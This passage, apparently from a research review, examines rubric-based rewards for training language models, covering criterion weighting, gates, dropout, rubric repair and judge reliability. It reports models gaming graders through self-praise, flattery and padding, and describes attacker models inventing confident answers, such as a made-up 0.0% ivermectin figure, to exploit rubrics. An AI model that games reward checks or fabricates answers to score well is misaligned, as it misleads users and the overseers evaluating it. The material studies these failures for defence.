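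All of this evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a model on rubrics with more fault criteria, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the drop in quality. When they repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, overall quality dropped by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria, so the balance of those criteria can't have affected its answers. The HealthBench prompts may just lead to less padding.

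The imbalance will be hard to remove because a doctor writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but can't foresee every false statement a model might add. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers them all, but the judge then has to check every claim in the answer. Judges using the rubric marked such criteria as met slightly more often after training, even though judges without it found the answers less accurate. Adding more of these criteria may achieve little unless the judge checks each claim.

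### Ten criteria of equal weight

A rubric can include the most dangerous mistake and still deduct few points for it. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is giving the correct dose. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other nine criteria scores 9 out of 10, while an answer that gets the dose right and meets six of the others scores 7.

| How the dose counts | Wrong dose, nine others met | Right dose, six others met |
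|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the rest | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Weight of 5, the rest 1 each | 9/14 = 0.64 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.70 |

The dangerous answer scores higher when all items have equal weight, but the safer answer scores higher when the dose has a weight of 5. A gate reduces the dangerous answer's score to zero.

The weight on the dose criterion has to be greater than 3 here, because the wrong-dose answer meets three more of the other criteria. To guarantee that a right dose beats a wrong one, the weight would have to be greater than 9. The Scale AI rubrics average about 26 criteria, so there it would have to be greater than 25, whereas a gate doesn't require this calculation.

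Raising the weight further above the threshold can have little effect. For example, if a group of eight has four answers of each kind, GRPO gives the wrong-dose answers an advantage of +1 under equal weights and −1 under either a weight of 5 or a gate.

A penalty and a bonus also have the same effect under GRPO, because replacing a 0.3 bonus for a right dose with a 0.3 penalty for a wrong one lowers every answer's score by 0.3. The exception is when scores have a floor, as in OpenAI's first clinical rubric, because the floor can cancel a penalty.

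Ordinary rubrics often give serious criteria too little weight. Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response", yet they give it a weight of 1.0, so two important criteria at 0.7 each together outweigh it. In the medical checklists of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 13.5% of the criteria were critical, 7.2% concerned formatting and 11.3% were duplicates. If all criteria had equal weight, the formatting and duplicate criteria would together count for more than the critical ones.

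*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to stay faithful to images, uses rubrics that list pitfalls as gates. If the judge finds one of these pitfalls in a response, the response loses all its credit, even if its final answer is correct. Avoiding a pitfall earns no credit. But the judge sees only the response and the criterion, not the image, so it is unlikely to notice a mistake that the rubric doesn't list.

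### What a gate costs

Suppose the judge wrongly fails the dose criterion in 5% of answers that give the right dose. The average score of the right-dose answer in the example then falls only from 0.70 to 0.665 (0.95 × 0.70), but in a group of eight right-dose answers, there is a 34% chance that the judge wrongly gives at least one a zero (1 − 0.95⁸). With 16 answers, the chance is 56%.

One such mistake can outweigh the real differences between answers in a group. Suppose eight answers all give the right dose, and four of them meet six of the other criteria while four meet seven. If the judge makes no mistakes, the weaker answers get an advantage of −1 and the better ones get +1, however the dose criterion is counted. The table shows the advantages after the judge wrongly marks the dose as incorrect in one of the better answers.

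| How the dose counts | Four weaker answers | Three better answers | Misjudged better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the rest | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Weight of 5 | +0.08 | +0.73 | −2.52 |
| Gate | +0.20 | +0.60 | −2.60 |

The gate shrinks the gap between better and weaker answers from 2 to 0.4, and the strongest push in the group moves the model away from a good answer. A weight of 5 does nearly as much damage. If the judge tends to fail doses written in micrograms, for example, the model will learn to avoid micrograms.

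A gate is, however, less sensitive to undeserved credit. If the judge still fails 5% of correct doses, the right-dose answer has a higher average score than the wrong-dose answer unless the judge passes more than 66.5% of wrong doses. With a weight of 5 instead of a gate, that limit is 35%. A gate therefore suits a mistake that makes the whole answer harmful, provided the judge rarely fails a correct answer. If the judge is less reliable, a discount like the one Lv and colleagues tested is safer.

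### Criteria added against hacking

A rubric can fail because a criterion has a loophole, or because no criterion covers what the model has started doing. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting the criterion in the first case and adding a constraint in the second. Two teams added criteria after seeing self-praise in their models' outputs.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long and complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it credit. The team added two questions to every rubric, asking whether the answer is free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and whether its last sentence is complete. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either question reduced the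 reward to 0.

In one example, a user asked for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the added questions wrote five jokes. The model trained without them followed most of its jokes with an explanation of which requirements they met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set until the text broke off.

He and colleagues write that the two questions fully solved the problem, but they don't report how many answers were affected with or without them. The trained model's score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but they had also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, so the gain can't be attributed to the added questions. The first question is also open to interpretation, and a judge could let a single sentence claiming success pass because it isn't "very verbose".

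The team did measure the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The model trained with it scored 58.1 on the benchmark, and the model rewarded for the share of criteria met scored 53.6. The benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours a model trained with all-or-nothing scoring. The team reports 55.7 for a half-and-half mixture, but the three scores behind that figure average 52.8, so the mixture may have done worse than either method alone.

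In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a separate rubric to catch tricks for raising the score. They read suspiciously high-scoring answers from early training runs, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote instructions for detecting two of them: praise for the user's question in the first sentence, and praise for the answer itself. An answer with either gets 0, whatever its other merits. They used this rubric in all later stages of training.

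Huang and colleagues say training became much more stable and they could run it for longer without sudden jumps in reward, but they give no figures for this and no matching run without the extra rubric. The final model, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, mostly in writing and emotional intelligence, but lost 1.85 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the same model and also found gains on open-ended tasks and losses on IFEval and IFBench. The losses probably come more from the mix of training tasks than from the extra rubric, since Huang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained on creative tasks alone.

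Under the rule against opening praise, an excellent answer that begins "Great question" gets no credit, but a judge that follows the instructions literally won't penalize the same words in the second sentence. A model trained with this rule as a gate also learns that a harmless courtesy is as bad as a useless answer.

These criteria target the tricks the two teams had already seen. None would catch a wrong dose in a modest, well-finished answer.

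### Omitting criteria at random

Adding criteria changes a rubric's text, while weights, gates and all-or-nothing scoring change only how a program combines the verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* also leaves the text unchanged and varies only which verdicts count at a given moment. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs rubrics before training, treats repair and dropout as complementary because dropout does not fix any defects in the text.

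At each training step, the method randomly leaves out some of each prompt's criteria, such as half, and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same subset, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by being graded on easier criteria. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method adds no grading work. Leaving out criteria is meant to stop a trick that meets one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to look well organised, from raising the reward at every step.

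The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reference judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench-Hard and the science models on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters). Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. Wrong credit is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected over the same steps.

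| Criteria omitted | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Medicine: wrong credit | Science: best score | Science: late score | Science: wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who regularly checks the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak. Even without dropout, the best science score was 67.5, about 10 points above the late score with dropout.

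With 60% of the criteria omitted, the late medical score was 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, scored lower still, at 27.0. The researchers suspect that it puts the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game. Because these weights depend on the judge's verdicts, the result provides little evidence about weighting a criterion by how much harm a failure would do.

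Many rubrics state a requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or omits each group as a whole. For the 8B model, this raised the late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

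Almost every result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated only one, training the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria omitted. Its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without this dropout, so the apparent benefit was 3 points in one run and nothing in the other. Most of the other medical differences are smaller than the gap between these two runs, so the large gains in science are better evidence.

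The reference judge also graded with each benchmark's rubric, so its scores can show that the model earned less undeserved credit, but not whether its answers contained fewer mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

Dropout also doesn't correct a bad set of weights. Suppose a developer randomly omits half of the ten equally weighted medical criteria at each step. When the dose criterion is included, the wrong-dose answer scores 0.80 and the right-dose answer averages 0.73. When it is omitted, they get 1.00 and 0.67. Over many steps the averages are still 0.90 and 0.70, so the dangerous answer still scores higher. The researchers suggest never omitting criteria that are too important to lose, but they haven't tested this. In this example the dose criterion would also need more weight, or a gate.

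## Rubrics that favour a confident false answer

Some rubrics require a false claim for full marks. Suppose a customer asks when a refund will reach the bank, and the shop's returns policy doesn't say. One criterion in the shop's rubric gives 0.3 for saying when the money will arrive. Even a perfectly accurate judge would give 0.7 to a polite reply that grants the refund but says it can't give a date, and 1.0 to the same reply with an invented date.

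Qin and colleagues studied this problem with ImpossibleRubrics (September 2026), a benchmark of 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence can't support the requested answer. The prompts push for an answer anyway, and the only honest response is to say that the evidence doesn't support one.

### How the test works

For every task, the researchers prepared an honest answer and a list of what such an answer must say and may not claim. Each test then has four steps:

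1. A model, the rubric writer, writes a rubric for the task. Its prompt doesn't mention that the task is impossible.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes an answer designed to score well on that rubric, whether or not the answer is honest.
3. A judge uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and the honest one.
4. A checker, which never sees the rubric or the scores, compares the attacker's answer with the list and looks for unsupported claims.

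The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the prepared honest answer and the checker finds that it breaks the list's rules. The second condition is needed because an honest answer written with the rubric in view could also outscore the prepared one. In the main results, Claude Opus 5 was both attacker and checker, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge.

### The ivermectin example

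One task draws on Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, a 2022 review of trials of the drug. The model-written rubric required a single percentage with no hedging. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The review's evidence is too uncertain to support any single figure, let alone one as precise as 0.0%. It found no trials of whether ivermectin prevents infection. For hospital patients, the estimated risk of death ranged from 86% lower with the drug to 151% higher. The evidence on outpatients was better, and Cochrane concluded that ivermectin probably makes little or no difference to deaths among them, but that estimate still ranged from 53% lower to 25% higher.

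The false answer scores higher because the rubric demands a single percentage and penalises hedging, and an invented number satisfies both requirements. An honest answer can't give a single percentage, because the evidence doesn't provide one. It also has to explain what remains uncertain, which the rubric penalises as hedging.

In two other tasks, the attacker answered only "3" to a request for a number to fill a table cell and only "Yes" to a request for one decisive word. Both answers scored 100, while the honest answers scored 10. A rubric that simply enforces the requested format can therefore reward a made-up answer.

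### How often the attacks succeeded

The researchers tested eleven rubric writers on a main set of 150 tasks (25 of each of six types) and a hard set of 45 tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for six of the writers and for two fixed kinds of rubric described below.

| Rubric | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
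| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Same generic rubric for every task | – | 64% |
| Faithful to the evidence | – | 0% |

The main set better shows how common the problem is. The hard set contains only tasks on which at least two rubric writers had already failed, so its failure rates are bound to be high. Some of those failures happened by chance. When Haiku 4.5 wrote three new rubrics for each hard task, its failure rate dropped from 98% to 82%.

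If someone asks a model for a single draft of a rubric, whether the attack works against it depends partly on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks the attack succeeded against some of the six rubrics but not others.

The type of task matters even more. For three Claude models on the main set, the attack succeeded on 52% to 60% of tasks with insufficient evidence, but never on tasks with a false premise. Tasks with insufficient evidence accounted for 43 of the 74 successful attacks across the three models.

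### Precise criteria with a wrong standard

The generic rubric asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. Seven of the eleven models did worse than the generic rubric on the hard set, even though they wrote a new rubric for each task. The researchers suggest that criteria such as "state the threshold" show the attacker which claim to invent.

The comparison is a little unfair to the tailored rubrics, since the researchers chose the hard tasks because they had defeated rubrics of that kind. Four of the seven models also did worse by only one to three tasks out of 45. Still, a tailored rubric should do much better than an instruction to penalise hedging, and it didn't for most of these models.

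Detail alone doesn't make a rubric easy to game. The rubrics faithful to the evidence were also specific to each task, and none of the 45 attacks against them succeeded. They rewarded the required honest statements and gave zero for any unsupported claim.

Specific criteria can help a rubric separate correct answers from false ones when they contain the right facts. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, using rubrics that drew on known medical facts. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that checked facts lowered this rate from 0.792 to 0.662. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

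Mehta and colleagues' advice to put the correct answer in a factual criterion works only if there is a correct answer. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, a criterion that requires a figure rewards making one up.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. A model-written rubric checks the calculation, so an answer that assumes 3% beats one that asks for the rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to ask for the missing rate. The assumed rate greatly affects the result, since a lump sum of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%.

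In another case, a user wants code that converts every possible SQL query into the format used by MongoDB, another database. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic and to define what the code will support. The model-written rubric requires full coverage, so the answer that admits the limit fails and one that falsely claims to handle everything passes.

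Zhang and colleagues had seven judges choose the better of two answers, using either rubrics they wrote themselves or human-written ones. Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human-written rubrics, rising from 57.8% to 84.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers.

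### Adding a warning to the rubric writer's prompt

The rubric writers in ImpossibleRubrics might have failed only because nobody had asked them to reward honesty. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, without revealing that the tasks were impossible.

| Rubric writer | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
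| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

The instruction probably helped, but many attacks still succeeded. Each figure comes from one rubric per task, and only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain. Across the three models, successful attacks on tasks with insufficient evidence fell from 31 to 20. On "objective conflict" tasks, another common type, they fell only from 27 to 23.

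The researchers also had three Claude models write rubrics for 48 answerable tasks, because a rubric that always rewarded caution would pass the whole benchmark but be useless in practice. In all 144 cases, the correct answer scored higher than both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer.

That test was too easy to prove much, since the generic rubric made no mistakes on it either. The researchers tried to make it harder by having the attacker write persuasive refusals to answerable questions. In 11 of 36 attempts, the attacker gave the correct answer instead. None of the 25 refusals it did write beat the correct answer. The researchers didn't run any of these checks on the rubrics written with the extra instruction, so they can't rule out that some of the instruction's benefit came from rewarding needless caution.

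### How much depends on the checker

The biggest weakness in these results is the checker, the model that looked for unsupported claims. The researchers took 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, with attacks written by GPT-5.5, and changed only the checker, keeping the answers and the judge's scores fixed.

| Checker | Rubrics exploited | Prepared honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) | 0 |
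| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) | 3 |

All three checkers objected to 15 answers, at least two objected to 28, and at least one objected to 36. Scale AI's researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three reference judges rejected it. Such a rule is cautious, but here it would count only 15 answers, little more than half the 28 counted by a majority vote.

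The strictest checker, GPT-5.6 Sol, isn't necessarily the least accurate. It rejected three of the prepared honest answers, but each had a real fault. One left out a required warning that the evidence came from a small study of a single organisation. One of the benchmark's authors had earlier graded 40 other answers without seeing the Opus checker's verdicts, and agreed with it on 38. Nobody has independently graded the 45 attacks, so the true rate is unknown.

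Changing the other models made much less difference. Opus 5 succeeded in 16 attacks, compared with 15 for GPT-5.5. Swapping the judge didn't change the outcome of any of 60 tests, although the checker had found a violation in only 10 of them.

The attacker's answer almost always gets the higher score, so the reported rate of successful attacks depends mostly on how often the checker finds a violation. Across 2,100 tests, the checker found violations in 522 answers, and 514 of those counted as successful attacks.

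The main results all come from the most lenient of the three checkers. With a stricter one, the share of exploitable rubrics might be higher than the reported 8% to 26%, and the ranking of the models could change. The perfect result for the faithful rubrics also comes from the lenient checker, and the researchers built those rubrics from the same lists that the checker uses. That result shows that a good rubric for these tasks is possible, but not that such a rubric would pass an independent check.

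### From one attack to a training run

The attacker in ImpossibleRubrics tries to exploit the rubric, whereas a model in training starts with its ordinary answers. The paper also includes a small test without an attacker, in which Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. A judge then used a rubric written by Claude Opus to pick the best answer to each task.

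In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the top-scoring answer was honest. In the other five tasks, all five answers broke the rules. Picking the top-scoring answer gave a dishonest answer in 28% of tasks, compared with 44% for picking at random. Early in training, a flawed rubric might therefore push a model towards honesty. Later, the model's answers will have changed to suit the rubric, and this experiment doesn't show what happens then.

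Training on other kinds of reward does give cause for concern. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that all four models it tested declined to answer unanswerable questions much less often after reinforcement fine-tuning. A reward that gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know" makes guessing worthwhile, because a guess might be right. The paper also describes a reward for unanswerable problems that gives 1 only for a refusal.

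*GRACE* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained with ARENA, a method whose reward doesn't allow for missing evidence. The model did well on answerable questions but made up answers to unanswerable ones. A model trained with TrustAlign, another method, correctly refused 96.6% of unanswerable questions but struggled with answerable ones. None of these experiments varied the wording of a rubric. They support the idea that rewards can teach a model to fabricate, but they don't corroborate the percentages in ImpossibleRubrics.

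### What carries over to customers' rubrics

Customers may write their own rubrics instead of asking a model to write them, and the results from *RubricBench* suggest that this can help a lot. But people also get standards wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, 10 of 48 human-written rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5, playing the role of experts, decided which criteria were essential, so some of these cases may reflect its opinion rather than a real fault in the rubric.

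HealthBench has similar problems, although physicians wrote its criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes a review of the benchmark for use in Japan. Reviewers flagged 67 items, and roughly a third of the problems came from the original criteria. One rubric for a question about cancer screening gave 7 points for listing other kinds of screening and 7 for general lifestyle advice, while other criteria in the same rubric penalised straying from the question.

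Human-written rubrics can also lack penalties for errors. When Farrow and colleagues added mistakes to medical answers, such as overconfident diagnoses and invented studies, the scores often stayed the same.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the rubric sets the right standard. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that a poor rubric can make every grade "consistent and wrong".

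Most customers' tasks are answerable, so the rates in ImpossibleRubrics shouldn't be taken as estimates for them. OpenAI advises customers to choose tasks on which experts working independently would agree. That rules out many ambiguous tasks, but it can still let through unanswerable ones, because experts can agree that a document doesn't answer a question.

OpenAI's security-policy example, described earlier, includes such a case. A customer asks whether the company encrypts data in transit, and the policy doesn't say, so the correct verdict is "needs review". With the verdict and the explanation each counting for half, OpenAI's sample scores for explanations lead to these rewards:

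| Verdict | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Needs review | A review is needed to confirm encryption in transit | 1.00 |
| Needs review | Yes, the company encrypts data in transit | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes, the company encrypts data in transit | 0.25 |
| No | Data is not encrypted in transit | 0.00 |

The separate verdict is a good safeguard because an honest answer scores highest. But the invented "yes" gets half marks for its explanation, even though the rubric gives 0 to an answer that "hallucinates policy details". If no answer in a group is "needs review", the invented "yes" scores higher than the invented "no", so training makes the invented "yes" more likely. Giving both invented answers 0 for their explanations would remove that incentive.

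## Rewriting a rubric and measuring the result

A flawed rubric often does the most damage near the top of its scale, where it may score an excellent answer no higher than a good one or give a bad answer full marks. Two teams have found ways to rewrite rubrics to fix these problems, and models trained with the new rubrics did better. Neither team measured how often the new wording rejects good answers, so a customer has to test that separately.

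### Comparing excellent answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why the top of the scale matters so much. They consider an idealised form of training that balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of its answers would make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the lower-scoring half would make up less than 1%. Ranking the low-scoring answers in the wrong order therefore hardly changes the result, but mistakes among the highest scores largely determine what the model learns.

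In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge uses the rubric to score a pool of answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish the two. The process can repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, the task is to give the likely diagnosis for a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers identify a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also requires urgent imaging, which only one answer recommends. That answer now scores 25 out of 27, and the other scores 22.

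The revision also has flaws. It adds 3 points for avoiding a wrong diagnosis, although the rubric already gives 3 for the right one, so an answer that gives only the correct diagnosis gets 6 of the 27 points. It also adds a point for noting that other nerves may be affected, which the prompt doesn't ask about. As printed, the higher-scoring answer doesn't mention other nerves but gets that point anyway, so either the printed answer is shortened or the judge made a mistake.

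The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answer over one from Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. PRBench is a set of professional questions with expert-written rubrics. Both benchmark scores are out of 100.

| How the rubric was made | Health: win rate | HealthBench | Finance: win rate | PRBench |
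|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

The good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the excellent ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied pool from 16 models. The model scored 30.0 on HealthBench and 22.2 on PRBench when it was trained to imitate excellent answers without any rubric.

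GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also decided the win rates. The researchers used one model for both so that differences between two models' judgments wouldn't affect the comparison, but the trained model may have partly learned to produce what GPT-4.1 rates highly. The benchmark scores show a similar trend and are better evidence because experts wrote the benchmark criteria.

In longer runs, models trained with the original rubric, or with one revised from a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Revising the rubric from several varied pairs delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even the revised rubrics were poor at separating strong answers. Their scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better of two answers in 47.9% of cases, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong.

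The method could also make a rubric too strict. GPT-4.1's instructions suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, and only 5.6% of the revisions the researchers classified made a criterion accept more approaches. The method also has no step to confirm that a difference between two answers makes one of them better. If one of the shop's two best replies happens to mention the kettle's warranty, the new rubric might require every reply to mention it.

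### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for bad answers that get full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, another model checks whether the defect is real and serious, without seeing the rubric.
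3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
4. The judge grades the same answer again. If it now fails a criterion, a reviewer model checks that the change is justified and doesn't exclude other correct answers.

The process runs for up to seven rounds, and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check for the mistake. A check on the continent wouldn't catch an invented population figure, though, so a repair may cover only the kind of error the attacker thought of.

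The researchers first tested how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score, counting ties as half. The table shows averages over nine sets of questions.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, describing defects without writing answers | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, writing answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
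| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric without also writing an answer lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1% on one set of difficult chat questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers. The full method raised accuracy to 78.7% on the same questions. On one benchmark, it increased the average number of criteria per rubric only from 4.36 to 4.66.

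Even the full method never grades a known good answer after a repair. The reviewer has instructions to protect alternative correct answers, but it relies on its own judgment. Accuracy on pairs can also miss damage, because a good answer can wrongly lose credit and still score higher than a bad one.

The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 real user prompts. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

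| Trained model | Before training | Rubric from the prompt alone | Zhang and colleagues' method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Without the length adjustment, Zhang and colleagues' method did slightly better than RubricArmor on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that longer answers accounted for some of its gain. The comparison isn't entirely fair to that method, because Yang and colleagues weighted all criteria equally, whereas the original version weights them from 1 to 3.

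RubricArmor also gave the best average on HealthBench-Hard for all three models, although none had trained on that benchmark's criteria. The smallest model's average rose from 25.2 to 27.2 with RubricArmor, but only to 25.4 with the rubric written from the prompt alone. Its accuracy score was lower with RubricArmor than with that simpler rubric, at 20.0 against 20.4. The researchers treat these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they didn't count undeserved credits during training.

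The method needs several model calls per round, and the researchers repeated it for every training prompt. A shop with one rubric for all its support mail would need to run it only once, but a rubric change prompted by one complaint would then apply to all the others. For example, a rule that replies must explain how to return a kettle makes no sense when the complaint is about a parcel that never arrived.

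### A test set for the new wording

A team can check a rewrite more directly by using both versions of the rubric to grade answers that experts have already labelled. OpenAI advises developers to collect answers from models and experts, decide what grade each deserves, check that the judge ranks them in the right order, and add edge cases as they come up. OpenAI scheduled its own Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, but a short script can make the same comparison.

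A judge can rank replies correctly and still give credit wrongly. If it wrongly credits three replies for giving a date, their order may not change. The experts should therefore label each criterion separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. They should also base their labels on what the shop wants, even where the rubric's wording differs. Otherwise they could agree with the judge that an invented date deserves credit.

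A useful test set contains several kinds of answers.

| Answers | Example from the shop | What the new rubric should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs of the current model | Replies to a sample of real complaints | Match the experts' labels more often |
| High-scoring outputs from a hacked run | Replies padded with stock sympathy | Refuse the undeserved credit |
| Unusual but correct answers | "You'll have the money before Friday" | Give the same credit as for an ordinary date |
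| Edited pairs | The same reply with and without the date | Change its verdict on timing only |

Scoring outputs from a hacked run with the new rubric tests whether the rewrite fixes the problem that prompted it. OpenAI's account of its rewritten clinical rubric doesn't include this test. The shop should use some of these outputs to write the new wording and keep the rest for the test. Otherwise, a rule that catches only the exact phrases it was based on will appear to work.

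Unusual correct answers are rare in an ordinary sample, so the shop has to collect them deliberately. Its staff could write some, or it could have several models answer the same complaint and ask an expert to confirm which answers are right. A judge using a brittle rubric will reject many of these unusual answers even if it grades ordinary replies well.

Edited pairs test whether the judge's verdict depends on the right part of the answer. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required, their judges still credited most of the answers. Splitting a criterion or adding a gate changes how verdicts turn into scores, so the shop should also compare the total scores of good and bad replies.

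### Harmless changes of wording

The survey of rubric research by Chen and colleagues reports that small changes in wording alter the verdicts of AI safety judges, citing *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Weng, Feng and Xie tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then label the actions "safe" or "unsafe".

A model rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three people compared each new version with the original on six points, including strictness and exceptions, and a version counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it matched on every point. The researchers also ran the original policy three times to see how often verdicts changed when the wording stayed the same. The table's last three columns show, in percentage points, how much more often verdicts changed with the new wording than on a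 rerun.

| Judge | Changed on a rerun | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Without the reruns, GPT-5.4-mini would look much more sensitive to wording than it is. For three of the four smaller judges, the overall effect was larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, showed no more changes than the reruns did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent wording, although a rerun might have produced some of those changes anyway.

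The researchers also made the policy more lenient. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and for every judge at least 99% of the changes were in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. The survey still lists this among the tests that judges broadly failed. The paper describes real and cosmetic changes as having comparable effects, although for every judge the real change had more than three times the effect of the cosmetic ones.

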